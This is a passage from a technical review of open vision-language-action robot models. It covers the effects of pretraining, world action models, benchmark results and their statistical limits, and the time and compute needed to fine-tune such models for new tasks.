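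Pretraining made a large difference for all three, while the choice of pretrained backbone mattered much less. All nine backbones scored between 44.8% and 60.4% in SimplerEnv. The smallest, Microsoft's Kosmos-2 with 1.7 billion parameters, scored highest, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lowest. This ranking is unreliable because each score comes from 96 trials, which gives a standard error of about five points, and the team reported the best of several training checkpoints. The drop of around 30 points without pretraining is too large to be noise.

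A backbone's general ability also did not reliably predict how well it could control a robot. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's scores on question-answering tests with its scores in the simulators. The correlation was strong in Calvin (0.84) but slightly negative in SimplerEnv (−0.36) and in a third simulator, Libero (−0.19). They estimated the general ability of the PaliGemma and Kosmos models from a few specialised tests, so these numbers are rough. For the Qwen models, they used results that Alibaba had published, including tests of reasoning about physical scenes. Such tests measure something related to robots, but the scores may be of little use in predicting how well a model would control one.

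Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on seven kinds of additional data, such as questions about distance, pointing and robot tasks, before converting them into robot models. All seven did slightly worse in Calvin than the originals. This casts some doubt on the Allen Institute's approach, although its backbone was trained on a broader mixture of data and the team did not test it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image encoder matters more than the language component. Freezing the encoder badly hurt performance, as the OpenVLA team also found, while freezing the word embeddings had almost no effect. But word embeddings are only a small part of the language model, and the rest was still being trained. A second experiment is stronger evidence. Training Qwen3-VL's language model to predict robot movements with a frozen encoder left success at about 28%, compared with 46% when the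 encoder was trained too. In both cases, the encoder stayed frozen during later policy training. As with the earlier RT-2 comparisons, none of these tests removes only the language pretraining.

They also share the weakness of using a very large network as the baseline without pretraining. Black and colleagues built a fairer baseline, π0-small, which has 470 million parameters, no vision-language pretraining and several changes to suit training without it. In their tests, it outperformed OpenVLA even when OpenVLA had trained on the same data. Producing movements in chunks and having plenty of robot data probably mattered more on those tasks than a pretrained language model.

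π0-small was much worse at following instructions, however. When a person broke a task into short commands, such as which object to pick up next, π0 improved substantially and π0-small did not. π0 was also seven times larger, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. Still, the result fits the pattern from RT-2.

A pretrained backbone doesn't guarantee that the robot follows instructions. Lin, Du and colleagues trained a policy on short movements in a stated direction, such as up or down, then changed the picture while keeping the instruction the same. With the matching picture, the policy moved in the right direction in 98% of 100 cases. Without a picture, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a picture from a recording of the opposite movement, it followed the instruction only 35% of the time.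 The policy had learned to infer the movement from the scene. The team suggests this is partly because a single recording contains hundreds of images but only one sentence. They tested one policy with a 1-billion-parameter backbone, so larger models may behave differently.

Lin, Arora and colleagues found that training on robot data alone degraded the backbone's representations of images and language, while mixing in image-and-text data preserved them. Adding this data made no significant difference to performance on tasks from the robot data.

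Xiaomi's experiments suggest that the amount of data now limits performance more than model size does. With 20,000 hours of recordings, increasing the model from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters reduced its errors in predicting movements, but adding data reduced them more.

### World action models

World action models are a competing group that starts from video instead of a vision-language model. They learn to predict future images and the robot's movements together. The idea is that a network that can predict how a cup slides when pushed has already learned something about physics, and then needs to learn which movements of a particular robot produce which results. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compares six of these models, including one from the LingBot family.

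Praxis-1 is a large open robot model from Runway, a company known for generating video. Runway introduced it in September 2026 and released the weights on 11 November under Apache 2.0. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the model has 27 billion parameters and predicts video and movements together. Runway's partners have run it on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. It runs on hardware ranging from data-centre processors to a computer small enough to fit on the robot. Runway reports that it scores higher than every open-weight VLA on a simulated benchmark.

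Runway's most important claim is that web video was as useful for pretraining as video of people steering robots. If this is right, the main training data would no longer be the expensive robot recordings that limited earlier models. The evidence comes from Runway's own research, and users still need some recordings from their own robot to adapt the model.

The main objection, argued by Fang and colleagues, is that generating future images before every movement takes too much computation for a robot that must react quickly. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) describes one way to avoid this, which is to train policies to predict both movements and the future, then run only the part that produces movements. The method worked with both vision-language models and image generators. The best result on one simulated benchmark came from FLUX.2, a published image generator, without any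 pretraining on robot data.

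## Laboratory and simulated tests

Most published evidence about robot models, like Runway's claim for Praxis-1, comes from simulators or from developers' own laboratory trials. Both use a list of tasks fixed in advance. The same model can score zero on one list and above 90% on another, so a score means little unless the reader knows the tasks and how much training the model had on them.

A success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task, while a progress score gives credit for parts of a task. If a robot has to put four dishes in a sink and manages two, the trial gets a progress score of 50% but counts as a failure in the success rate.

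### OpenVLA against RT-2-X

In 2024 the OpenVLA team compared its model with RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo. RT-1-X and RT-2-X are the versions of Google's models that O'Neill and colleagues retrained on pooled data. Octo has 93 million parameters and no vision-language backbone. Each model attempted 17 tasks ten times each on a WidowX arm and 12 tasks five times each on the Google robot, with the same starting positions for every model. The table adds up the task-by-task results in *OpenVLA*.

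| Test | Trials per model | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, all tasks | 170 | 18.5% | 20.0% | 50.6% | 70.6% |
| WidowX, objects and instructions absent from its training data | 40 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| WidowX, choosing the object named in the instruction | 30 | 30% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Google robot, all tasks | 60 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 78.3% | 85.0% |

Over all 230 trials, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than RT-2-X's, and nearly all of the difference came from the tests on the WidowX. On the Google robot, each model succeeded in 29 of 35 trials on the seven unfamiliar tasks, and OpenVLA did better only on the familiar ones. RT-2-X did better in only one category, the one in the table's second row, by one success in 40 trials.

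RT-2-X was also at a disadvantage on the WidowX. Its developers had trained it on BridgeData V2 without removing the zero movements, so it tended to freeze. The OpenVLA team could not retrain RT-2-X, which is closed, so they had the robot perform the model's second most likely action, as RT-2-X's developers had done. The team thinks retraining would have worked better. Part of OpenVLA's 16.5-point lead therefore comes from cleaner training data.

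On 8 of the 17 WidowX tasks, the team gave half a mark for a partial result, such as moving towards the correct object. The 70.6% success rate therefore includes some credit for partial results. The team ran these tests in a copy of a sink scene from the training data, but with different objects, lighting and starting positions.

The computer running the model also affected the score. In a separate test of 80 trials per version, storing OpenVLA's parameters as 8-bit numbers slowed it to 1.2 movements a second, and its success rate fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. The compressed model predicted recorded movements about as accurately as the original. The team attributes the lower success rate to the slower speed, which changed how the arm moved.

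### What ten trials can show

Robot trials are slow and expensive, so a typical task gets ten attempts. For *n* trials with an observed success rate *p*, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result at 95% confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 49% to 94%. With 20 successes in 25 trials, the interval is still about 61% to 91%. A robot that fails all ten trials could have a true success rate as high as 28%. A team needs about 385 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of telling one that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time.

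By this standard, OpenVLA's 20-point lead on the WidowX is too large to be chance, while its lead of under 7 points on the Google robot is smaller than one standard error of the difference. The formula also assumes that every trial happens under the same conditions. The interval applies to one task in one room, so it understates the uncertainty about a model's general ability.

Running more trials doesn't remove bias. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* that operators who know which model is running may make small adjustments during a trial. In their procedure, software sorts the models into groups of four to eight, replaces their names with aliases and shuffles the order. The operator runs each trial and records success or failure without knowing which model is being tested. The OpenVLA team's identical starting positions prevent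 a model from getting an easier arrangement of objects, but they don't stop a scorer's expectations from affecting the results, and half marks leave room for judgement.

### New homes, new robots and new tasks

Physical Intelligence designed the tests in *π0.5* (2025) around places absent from the training data. In three real homes, a wheeled robot with two arms put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, tasks that took roughly two to five minutes. The team ran ten trials of each task and scored them by the steps completed. It reports that π0.5 succeeded consistently in every home, but under this scoring that does not mean the robot usually finished the task.

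The team built mock kitchens and bedrooms to compare models. It trained versions of the model on recordings from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of examples the same. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms themselves, which is good evidence that varied recordings let a model cope with a new room.

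However, the training data included about 400 hours of the same kinds of robot doing similar cleaning and tidying in about 100 homes. The robots still made some errors, such as repeatedly opening and closing a drawer while putting things away.

π0.5 did much worse on another team's robot. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), the model had no training on the robot used in the test. It reached the correct cube in 80% of trials and the correct unfamiliar object in 70%, but never managed to grasp one. The team attributes this to differences from the robots in π0.5's training data, such as the gripper and the position of the overhead camera. The understanding of instructions transferred to the new robot and the physical skill did not, which matches the pattern from RT-2.

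X Square Robot argues that most teams report results only after fine-tuning, which hides what pretraining alone achieves. It therefore tested Wall-OSS-0.5 without fine-tuning on 17 real tasks, running each ten times on its own robots. Twelve tasks resembled ones in the pretraining data, and five were held out. The table shows average progress scores, out of 100, at successive points in training.

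| Training steps | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 350,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seen tasks | 26.1 | 31.7 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| 5 unseen tasks | 24.2 | 41.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 47.6 | 53.6 |

The unseen average more than doubled, although it fell for a long stretch in the middle. On the unseen tasks, the robot scored 82 at tightening a rope, 60 at pouring beans and 58 at placing toys in a basket, so the other two must average about 34. Across the whole suite, it scored 100 at sorting blocks but 10 at folding a towel and 9 at plugging in a charger. According to the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, "unseen" means that nobody had recorded the identical task on that robot. Public data in the training mix may include similar tasks.

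These progress scores can be much higher than success rates. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), the paper on LingBot-VLA, reports both measures for tasks on a wheeled humanoid robot. On 18 of them, π0.5 averaged 28% progress and 16% success. On one task it reached 57% progress but succeeded in 13% of trials. A version of LingBot-VLA reached 45% progress on another task without ever completing it.

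### Near-perfect scores in simulation

A simulator can easily run thousands of trials and repeat them exactly. Many near-perfect results come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks published in 2023. X Square Robot reports a peak of 96.5% on it with a policy that started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and a new action expert. The policy trained on data from the simulator, without the company's pretraining on real robots. A policy can therefore score close to 100% on LIBERO without any training on physical robots.

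LIBERO also barely distinguishes between policies that ought to differ. Wang and colleagues gave their policies only five demonstrations of each LIBERO task. Policies pretrained on about 180 million frames of robot data averaged between 82.3% and 84.5%, depending on how they represented movements, while policies without that pretraining averaged between 79.9% and 85.0%. Pretraining helped by 6 to 8 points only when the team froze the vision-language backbone. Other researchers have since published two harder versions, LIBERO-Plus to analyse robustness and LIBERO-PRO to measure ability beyond memorization.

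RoboCasa simulates everyday household tasks and covers more kinds of activity than LIBERO, but developers also train their policies in the simulator before testing them. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) criticizes RoboCasa's 2026 successor, RoboCasa365, because its scores were not checked against results from real robots. X2Real, X Square Robot's own benchmark of 44 tasks, keeps training and test scenes separate and varies the lighting, objects, instructions and robot. The best of four fine-tuned policies succeeded in 53.9% of trials under conditions like those in training and 34.3% under new conditions. X Square Robot competes with the developers of some of these policies, but the size of the drop is plausible and does not depend on which policy came first.

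### Harder benchmarks

NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 has 120 simulated tasks. Most systems attempted each task ten times, for 1,200 trials in total, but AMP1 and Lakeside made 3,000. The table shows selected success rates from NVIDIA's leaderboard in mid-November 2026.

| System | NVIDIA's category | All tasks | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Agentic language model | 86.0% | 86.8% | 79.1% |
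| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agentic language model | 57.1% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Lakeside | LWM | 51.0% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 51.6% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 46.2% | 46.9% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 42.9% | 49.1% | 28.2% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 29.7% | 13.5% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 15.5% | 20.2% | 2.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 7.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
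| π0 | VLA | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| paligemma-binning | VLA | 3.4% | 3.4% | 0% |

Praxis-1 ranks fifth, but Runway's announcement prints a shorter table that leaves out the four systems above it. One of those, BiMind v0.5, is a VLA, so Runway's claim that Praxis-1 outperforms every open-weight VLA holds only if BiMind's weights are not public. The gaps between Praxis-1 and its neighbours, BiMind above and FLUX 3 Action below, are about one and a half standard errors each, so the order of the three could easily change if the test were repeated. Praxis-1's lead over π0.5 is much too large to be chance.

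AMP1 is far ahead of the other entries. Judging by NVIDIA's label, it seems to have more in common with the code-writing planners of 2022 than with OpenVLA, and it also appears to receive depth measurements that Praxis-1 and π0.5 do not. The last entry uses the PaliGemma backbone and, judging from its name, OpenVLA's style of binned movements. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 also use PaliGemma, and their scores range from 5.0% to 28.0%, which is further evidence that the backbone alone does not determine how well a robot model performs.

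*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) introduces eight tasks that require a robot to reason about a cluttered scene. The robot might have to find an object behind others, take one out of a closed drawer or pick up a pan by its handle. In another task, two upturned mugs are dropped onto a surface, one of them over a ball, and the robot must lift the mug covering the ball. The team generated 500 or 1,000 simulated scenes for each task. They kept a scene only if a planner with full knowledge of it could do the task, so every scene is solvable.

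The five policies tested were π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, the world action model DreamZero and the Allen Institute's own MolmoAct2. The highest score on any task was DreamZero's 26.6% on grasping an object by the right part. All five scored zero at taking objects out of closed containers, and none passed 0.3% at stacking blocks by size or finding the ball. The ball task requires remembering earlier images, which none of the five can do. A system with memory, which combined a Google vision-language model with a separate grasping policy, found the ball 28.2% of the time. The same grasping policy found it 17.3% of the time when it chose a mug at random.

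The policies tended to fail in the same scenes. In 1,000 scenes with a partly hidden object, π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2 all succeeded in the same 38, compared with about five expected if their successes were independent. All five policies had trained on DROID, the dataset that OpenVLA struggled to learn from. The team labelled 396 DROID recordings and found four or more objects close to the target in fewer than one in five. They suspect that the data explains the failures more than the design of any one model does. If so, better recordings could improve many open models at once, but the team did not retrain any policy to check.

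*VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few benchmarks that score safety. Its 170 tasks fall into four groups: safety, distracting objects, extrapolation and long sequences. Each task has three levels of difficulty, and the models train only on the easiest. The safety tasks report a cumulative cost alongside the success rate, so a policy can complete a task and still score badly on safety. The team found that leading VLAs tended to memorize, took little account of the safety constraints and could not combine learned skills into longer sequences.

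### Following the instruction or the picture

A policy that has memorized what people usually do in a scene can score well without using the instruction. The policy that Lin, Du and colleagues tested mostly followed the picture when it conflicted with the instruction. The OpenVLA team had checked for this in its language tests on the WidowX by giving the robot two different instructions in the same scene, such as putting the eggplant in the pot and then putting the red bottle in it. A policy that relied only on the picture would go for the same object both times and get about half the points. OpenVLA scored 27 out of 30, so it was using the instruction. Octo and RT-1-X scored 12 and 9, no better than a policy that ignored the instruction.

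Guru and colleagues found that the policies acted on the wrong object about 30% of the time in cluttered scenes. Success fell by more than half when five or more objects were near the target, compared with none. In a sample of 200 scenes, choosing the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop.

Instructions about how to handle an object had hardly any effect on success rates. The team told policies to "pick up the hot pan", then to pick it up by the handle, then just to pick it up. When any grasp counted as a success, the success rate roughly doubled, so the policies could often lift the object but did not grasp the part the instruction called for. This may be because DROID's instructions almost never mention a part to grasp.

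Physical Intelligence measured whether the robot chose the right object separately from whether it put the object in the right place. Leaving web data out of π0.5's training made no significant difference to its performance on the household chores, but made it significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object.

### How well simulation predicts real robots

Researchers building the newer benchmarks compare simulated scores with real ones. NVIDIA says its ranking correlates strongly with that of RoboArena, which compares policies on real robots. The X2Real team adjusted its simulated arms until their movements matched those of the real arms to within millimetres, and reports a correlation of 0.84 for a model trained only on real data. Guru and colleagues compared five policies in cluttered scenes, using 295 real trials and 1,000 simulated ones per policy, and found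 a correlation of 0.79.

With only five policies, a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. The ranking is more informative, because the five policies came out in the same order in simulation and on real robots, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Simulators can probably separate clearly better policies from clearly worse ones. But simulated scores, such as Praxis-1's 46.2%, do not predict how often a real robot will succeed, because the correlation would be the same if every simulated score were half the real one.

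Vision-language models cannot yet replace people in scoring robot trials. Guru and colleagues tested four models on classifying recordings as a success or one of four kinds of failure. The best averaged 51.6% accuracy. Some often mistakenly identified an attempted grasp when the gripper had touched nothing.

Both kinds of test leave out much that would matter to someone relying on a robot. The tasks are short, and in the laboratory a person resets the scene after each attempt. A robot that succeeds at 80% of individual tasks would complete five in a row only about a third of the time, if its failures were independent and it could not recover from them. The developer or benchmark author chooses the tasks, the objects and usually the room. VLA-Arena measures whether a policy respects constraints during an ordinary task, but none of these benchmarks measures whether a policy would carry out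 an instruction to cause harm.

A low score without training on the task also doesn't set an upper limit on what a builder could achieve. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* reports that π0.5 scored 0% on each of ten simulated tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark, then 90.8% after training on demonstrations from a motion planner in the same simulator. The retrained model scored 51.6% with a different simulated robot.

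## What it takes to adapt an open model to a new task

A motion planner produced the demonstrations that sharply raised π0.5's score in simulation. On a physical robot, a person has to record demonstrations. Adapting an open model therefore takes an operator's time as well as computing, and the builder needs access to the robot.

### Adapting OpenVLA in 2024

The OpenVLA team adapted their model to seven tasks on the Franka, a research arm with seven joints. They used 10 to 150 demonstrations per task and trained all 7.2 billion parameters on eight A100s. Training took 5 to 15 hours per task, depending on the number of demonstrations. That is 40 to 120 GPU-hours, compared with 21,500 for the original training run.

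The OpenVLA team trained OpenVLA, Octo and Diffusion Policy, a method that learns a task from scratch without a language model, on the same demonstrations and ran 129 trials of each. OpenVLA had the highest average success rate and was the only one to succeed at least half the time on every task. But Diffusion Policy matched or beat it on narrow tasks with a single instruction, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and moved more smoothly. OpenVLA did better when there were several objects and the instruction determined which one to move. A robot that repeats one fixed job may therefore not need a language model.

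### Training 1.4% of the parameters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to fine-tune a model. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and each layer multiplies its input by them. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in every matrix. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, then *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns, where *r* is the rank. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, which together hold *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers, compared with *mn* in *W*. Many of the matrices in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 are 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, *B* and *A* together hold 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Across all of OpenVLA, the share is 1.4%.

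The OpenVLA team compared LoRA with other ways of training only part of the model, testing each in 33 trials on the Franka. Memory is the amount needed to train on 16 examples at a time.

| What training changes | Parameters trained | Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,188 million | 163.3 GB | 69.7% |
| Everything except the image encoder | 6,760 million | 156.2 GB | 47.0% |
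| Image encoder, token embeddings and last layer | 914 million | 64.0 GB | 62.1% |
| Token embeddings and last layer | 465 million | 51.4 GB | 30.3% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 98 million | 59.7 GB | 68.2% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 195 million | 60.5 GB | 68.2% |

Which parameters were trained mattered more than how many. Training only the last layer and the token embeddings changed nearly five times as many parameters as LoRA and succeeded less than half as often. LoRA makes a small adjustment in every layer, including those of the image encoder. Doubling its rank brought no improvement, so the size of the adjustment was not what limited success. This is probably because the model can already recognize objects, reach for them and grasp them, and needs only a modest correction throughout its layers for a new arm, camera and table. In Wang and colleagues' five-demonstration tests on LIBERO, leaving the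 backbone unchanged similarly lowered average success from 80–85% to 66–75%.

The evidence that LoRA matches full training is weaker than the two success rates make it seem. The gap between them is half a trial out of 33, and with so few trials the true gap could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. The team also ran these tests on a smaller version of OpenVLA that had one image encoder and was trained on less robot data.

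LoRA took 10 to 15 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, whereas full training used eight. The team describes this as an eightfold reduction in compute, which is right for the longest full training runs, but the reduction is about fourfold for the shortest. The LoRA runs used 59.7 GB of memory, more than twice the 24 GB on an RTX 4090, although the paper's abstract says LoRA makes it possible to fine-tune OpenVLA on consumer graphics cards. Training on fewer examples at a time would need less memory, but the model alone takes up 15 GB before training begins.

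### Running the model in 7 GB of memory

Running an adapted model takes much less memory than training it, and quantization reduces the amount further by storing each parameter with fewer bits. OpenVLA normally uses 16 bits per parameter. In 80 trials on the WidowX arm, a 4-bit version used 7.0 GB of memory instead of 16.8 GB and succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% at 16 bits.

The 8-bit version was more precise than the 4-bit version but did worse because it ran too slowly. Quantization adds arithmetic, but at 4 bits the graphics card has much less data to move, which makes up for the extra time. The 4-bit model produced three movements a second on the team's processor, closer to the five a second in the recordings. At 7 GB, it should fit on a mid-range gaming card.

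### Recent demonstration budgets

Later teams use similar amounts of data. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) used 20 demonstrations per task on a Franka, with exactly the same objects throughout. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) used 50 for a one-armed task and 100 for a two-armed one, because two arms are harder to coordinate.

Training still tends to run on data-centre hardware. *VILAS* (2026) adapted π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on an Nvidia H200 with 141 GB of memory, using 100 demonstrations. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) trained all of π0.5's parameters on one H200 with the official training code, and used consumer RTX 4090 cards only to run the trained policy.

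A builder may not need a model already trained on robots. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) began with Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose vision-language model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on 30 demonstrations per task for a small industrial arm, the UR3. The paper reports that the model could then complete tasks that had been too hard for it before fine-tuning, including ones that needed precise orientation or longer sequences of movements. By comparison, OpenVLA's developers used 970,000 recordings to turn a vision-language model into a robot policy. If other teams can repeat the result, people could adapt a newly released general model to a robot within days, without waiting for a robotics company to build on it.

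### One hundred demonstrations, five models, four robots

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, ran a much larger test of adaptation in September and October 2026. They used the SO-101, a small low-cost arm; the Franka; a pair of arms called the Bimanual-YAM; and the G1, a humanoid made by Unitree. Each robot had five tasks, such as closing a laptop, stacking cups or sweeping tissues into a dustpan. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations of every task. The team then trained five models on the same recordings, following each developer's own recipe, and gave each model 25 trials per task. In this part of the project, called the Fine-tune Track, the average success rates were:

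| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | 82.4% | 77.6% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| Franka | 42.4% | 84.0% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 40.8% |
| Bimanual-YAM | 20.0% | 93.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| G1 humanoid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

π0.5 was the most dependable. Leaving out the humanoid, it succeeded at least 68% of the time on 14 of 15 tasks. The exception was putting a cube in a drawer and closing it with the SO-101, at 48%. But the five models together averaged only about 53% on those 15 tasks, so 100 demonstrations do not guarantee a working robot.

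A model's success on one task was also a weak predictor of its success on another. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 put the marker in its holder 22 times but never opened the drawer far enough to count as a success. Of the 75 combinations of model and task on the three simpler robots, eight succeeded in every trial and 12 in none. Two of those 12 scored zero because operators stopped the test for safety, one of them after a single trial.

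MolmoAct2 closed or nearly closed the laptop in 24 of 25 trials but shut it completely in only seven. It had learned most of the movement but not the last part.

The training recipe can matter as much as the data. Nguyen and colleagues first trained only the part of GR00T N1.7 that produces movements, in very large batches. That part received too few updates and learned to output the same movement whatever the camera showed. They then trained the whole model for every robot except the SO-101, where they followed NVIDIA's default and left the backbone frozen. GR00T had its best results on the SO-101. The tasks differed between robots, so this doesn't show that freezing helped, but a builder cannot assume one recipe will work everywhere.

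On the humanoid, the five models failed all 625 trials. Their average progress scores ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, which overstates what the robot could do because walking forward earned the first point on four of the five tasks. The tasks took place in real homes in Malaysia and required the robot to complete five to seven steps in a row, such as walking, bending, grasping and turning around.

*RoboColosseum* describes blinding only for a separate set of trials without fine-tuning, so the scorers in the Fine-tune Track may have known which model was running. Some of the team had also helped build MolmoAct2, but it did not lead on any robot, so there is little sign that their involvement affected the results.

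### A test rig for about $1,050

In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation on a cheaper setup, an SO-101 arm and two cameras in a photographer's light box, which cost about $1,050 in total. They recorded 50 demonstrations for each of ten tasks and trained every model on all 500 together. π0.5 succeeded in 54% of 50 trials, π0 in 34% and SmolVLA in 26%. Three policies trained on the 500 demonstrations alone succeeded in 12% to 18%. With 50 trials, π0.5's true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 67%, but its lead over the policies without pretraining is too large to be chance.

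The team then changed eight of the tasks, and π0.5's success rate on them was 35%. It folded a towel of a new colour in four of five attempts. But it failed all ten attempts to lift a bowl or press a button a number of times that was not in the demonstrations. Like the other policies, it could not keep track of how many times it had done something.

A person who had never worked on the project built a second copy of the rig elsewhere, and the team ran the same models on it without further training. On the five tasks that had gone best, π0.5 succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 72% on the original rig. Demonstrations from one robot can therefore work on another, but the team had worked hard to make the two rigs match. Both had the same light box, the builder lined up the cameras against reference images, and the software corrected for small differences between the arms.

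The rig's price doesn't cover everything needed for adaptation. The operator recorded demonstrations by moving a second SO-101 arm by hand while the first copied it, but the parts list counts the second arm as optional. The price also excludes the computer and the H200 processors on which the team trained π0.5.

### The cost of one new task

No study reports the full cost of adding one task, but the published figures allow an estimate. If a builder needs *N* good demonstrations, each lasting *d* seconds with *s* seconds to reset the scene, and discards a share *q* of the attempts, the recording time is:

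T = N(d + s) / (1 − q)

Nguyen and colleagues gave the policies 20 to 30 seconds for each Franka task. Suppose a person's demonstration takes 25 seconds, a reset takes 30 seconds, and one attempt in five is unusable. Collecting 100 usable demonstrations would then take about 1.9 hours. The demonstrations in *VILAS* last 1,200 frames each, or 40 seconds if the cameras record 30 frames a second, so the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

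| Step | One-armed task | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recording 100 demonstrations | 1.9 hours of a person's time | The estimate above |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 10 to 15 hours on one A100 | OpenVLA |
| 25 test trials | 0.4 hours of a person's time | The same trial and reset times |

A builder with a working robot could therefore add a simple task in about a day, with less than three hours of human work. If an A100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the training costs $20 to $30, or $80 to $240 if it updates every parameter. The training figures come from a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters, and smaller models may train faster. Harder tasks take longer to record. 100 demonstrations take 4.2 hours at the 90 seconds that some two-armed tasks allow, and 6.3 hours at the humanoid's 150 seconds.

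The same recordings can also be used to train several models. If Nguyen and colleagues had kept only the best of their five models for each task, the average over the 15 tasks that did not use the humanoid would have been about 91%, compared with 85% for π0.5 alone. The 91% is somewhat inflated, because the same trials are used to choose the best model and to score it. This approach would require five training runs and five rounds of testing, but no more recording.

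### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate assumes that the robot, cameras and software already work together, and getting them to do so can be the hardest part. In one research project, OpenVLA and a faster successor looked promising on recorded data but controlled a physical UR5e, an industrial arm, unstably. The model was part of the problem, but the coordinate frames, the meaning of each number in an action, the timing between images and movements, and the image processing also had to match between recording and operation. A mistake in any of these can ruin a policy even when its training loss is low.

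Fine-tuning also assumes that the robot will work where the operator recorded the demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues recorded theirs at the test site with the same robot, so a rate such as π0.5's 84.0% on the Franka applies to a robot that stays at that site. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 ranked last of the five models on that arm in the project's blind trials of new tasks. Recording in varied places can reduce this dependence, as Physical Intelligence showed with data from about 100 homes, but it takes far more than two hours.

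Results also vary widely between teams that start from the same model. *ε̃: Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 with LoRA on an xArm6 arm, using 50 demonstrations for each of ten tasks. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 40% of 50 trials and frequently pressed down into an object until the robot stopped. The team's modified version reached 68% with the same demonstrations. With 50 to 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5's average success rate has ranged from 40% to 93.6% on arms and was zero on the humanoid.

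Clean demonstrations also leave out disturbances that a robot may meet in use. *Imagining Recovery* recorded only undisturbed runs, so its training data contained no collisions, displaced objects or instructions that changed halfway through. A builder who wants the robot to cope with such events has to record them as well or find another method.

Letting the robot practise takes robot time but spares the operator much of the work of recording demonstrations. In *Policy Agnostic RL* (2024), OpenVLA had to put a vegetable on a plate and leave a fried chicken wing alone. Without new training, it succeeded in 40% of 50 trials and often grabbed the wing. After 40 minutes of reinforcement learning on the robot, it succeeded 70% of the time. This method is easiest when the model already succeeds occasionally, because a robot that always fails gets no reward to learn from.

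Recording time and computation grow with the number of tasks. At the rates above, 100 simple tasks would take about 190 hours of recording and 1,000 to 1,500 GPU-hours, which a small company or a university group could afford. It would still have to test the model on each task separately and make more recordings for new tasks, new robots and sometimes new rooms.

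## Blind trials in unfamiliar places

Fine-tuning mainly prepares a robot for particular tasks in particular places. A robot that moves between homes or offices will also face tasks that nobody has demonstrated there. Researchers measure how well a model handles such tasks with zero-shot tests, in which it attempts a task it wasn't trained for. Two projects, RoboArena in 2025 and RoboColosseum in 2026, have run these tests on physical robots on a large scale.

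Both projects use the same basic design. An operator sets up a scene with whatever objects are at hand and writes an instruction, such as putting some toy ducks in a mug. Software picks two policies and connects them to the robot without telling the operator which they are. One policy attempts the task, the operator puts everything back, and the other policy tries. The operator scores how far each one got and records which did better. Each project combines many such comparisons to rank the policies.

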